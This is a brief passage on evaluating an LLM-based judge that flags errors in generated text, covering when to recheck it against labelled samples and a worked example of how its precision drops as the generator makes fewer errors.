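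The developer should repeat the check after changing the judge's model or prompt, which takes little work because the labelled sample can be reused. New labels are needed for a new domain or a much better generator, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge finds 75% of the errors and raises 0.2 false alarms per text. If the texts average 0.8 errors each, three quarters of the errors it reports are real. If the generator improves to 0.1 errors per text, only about a quarter of them are real.
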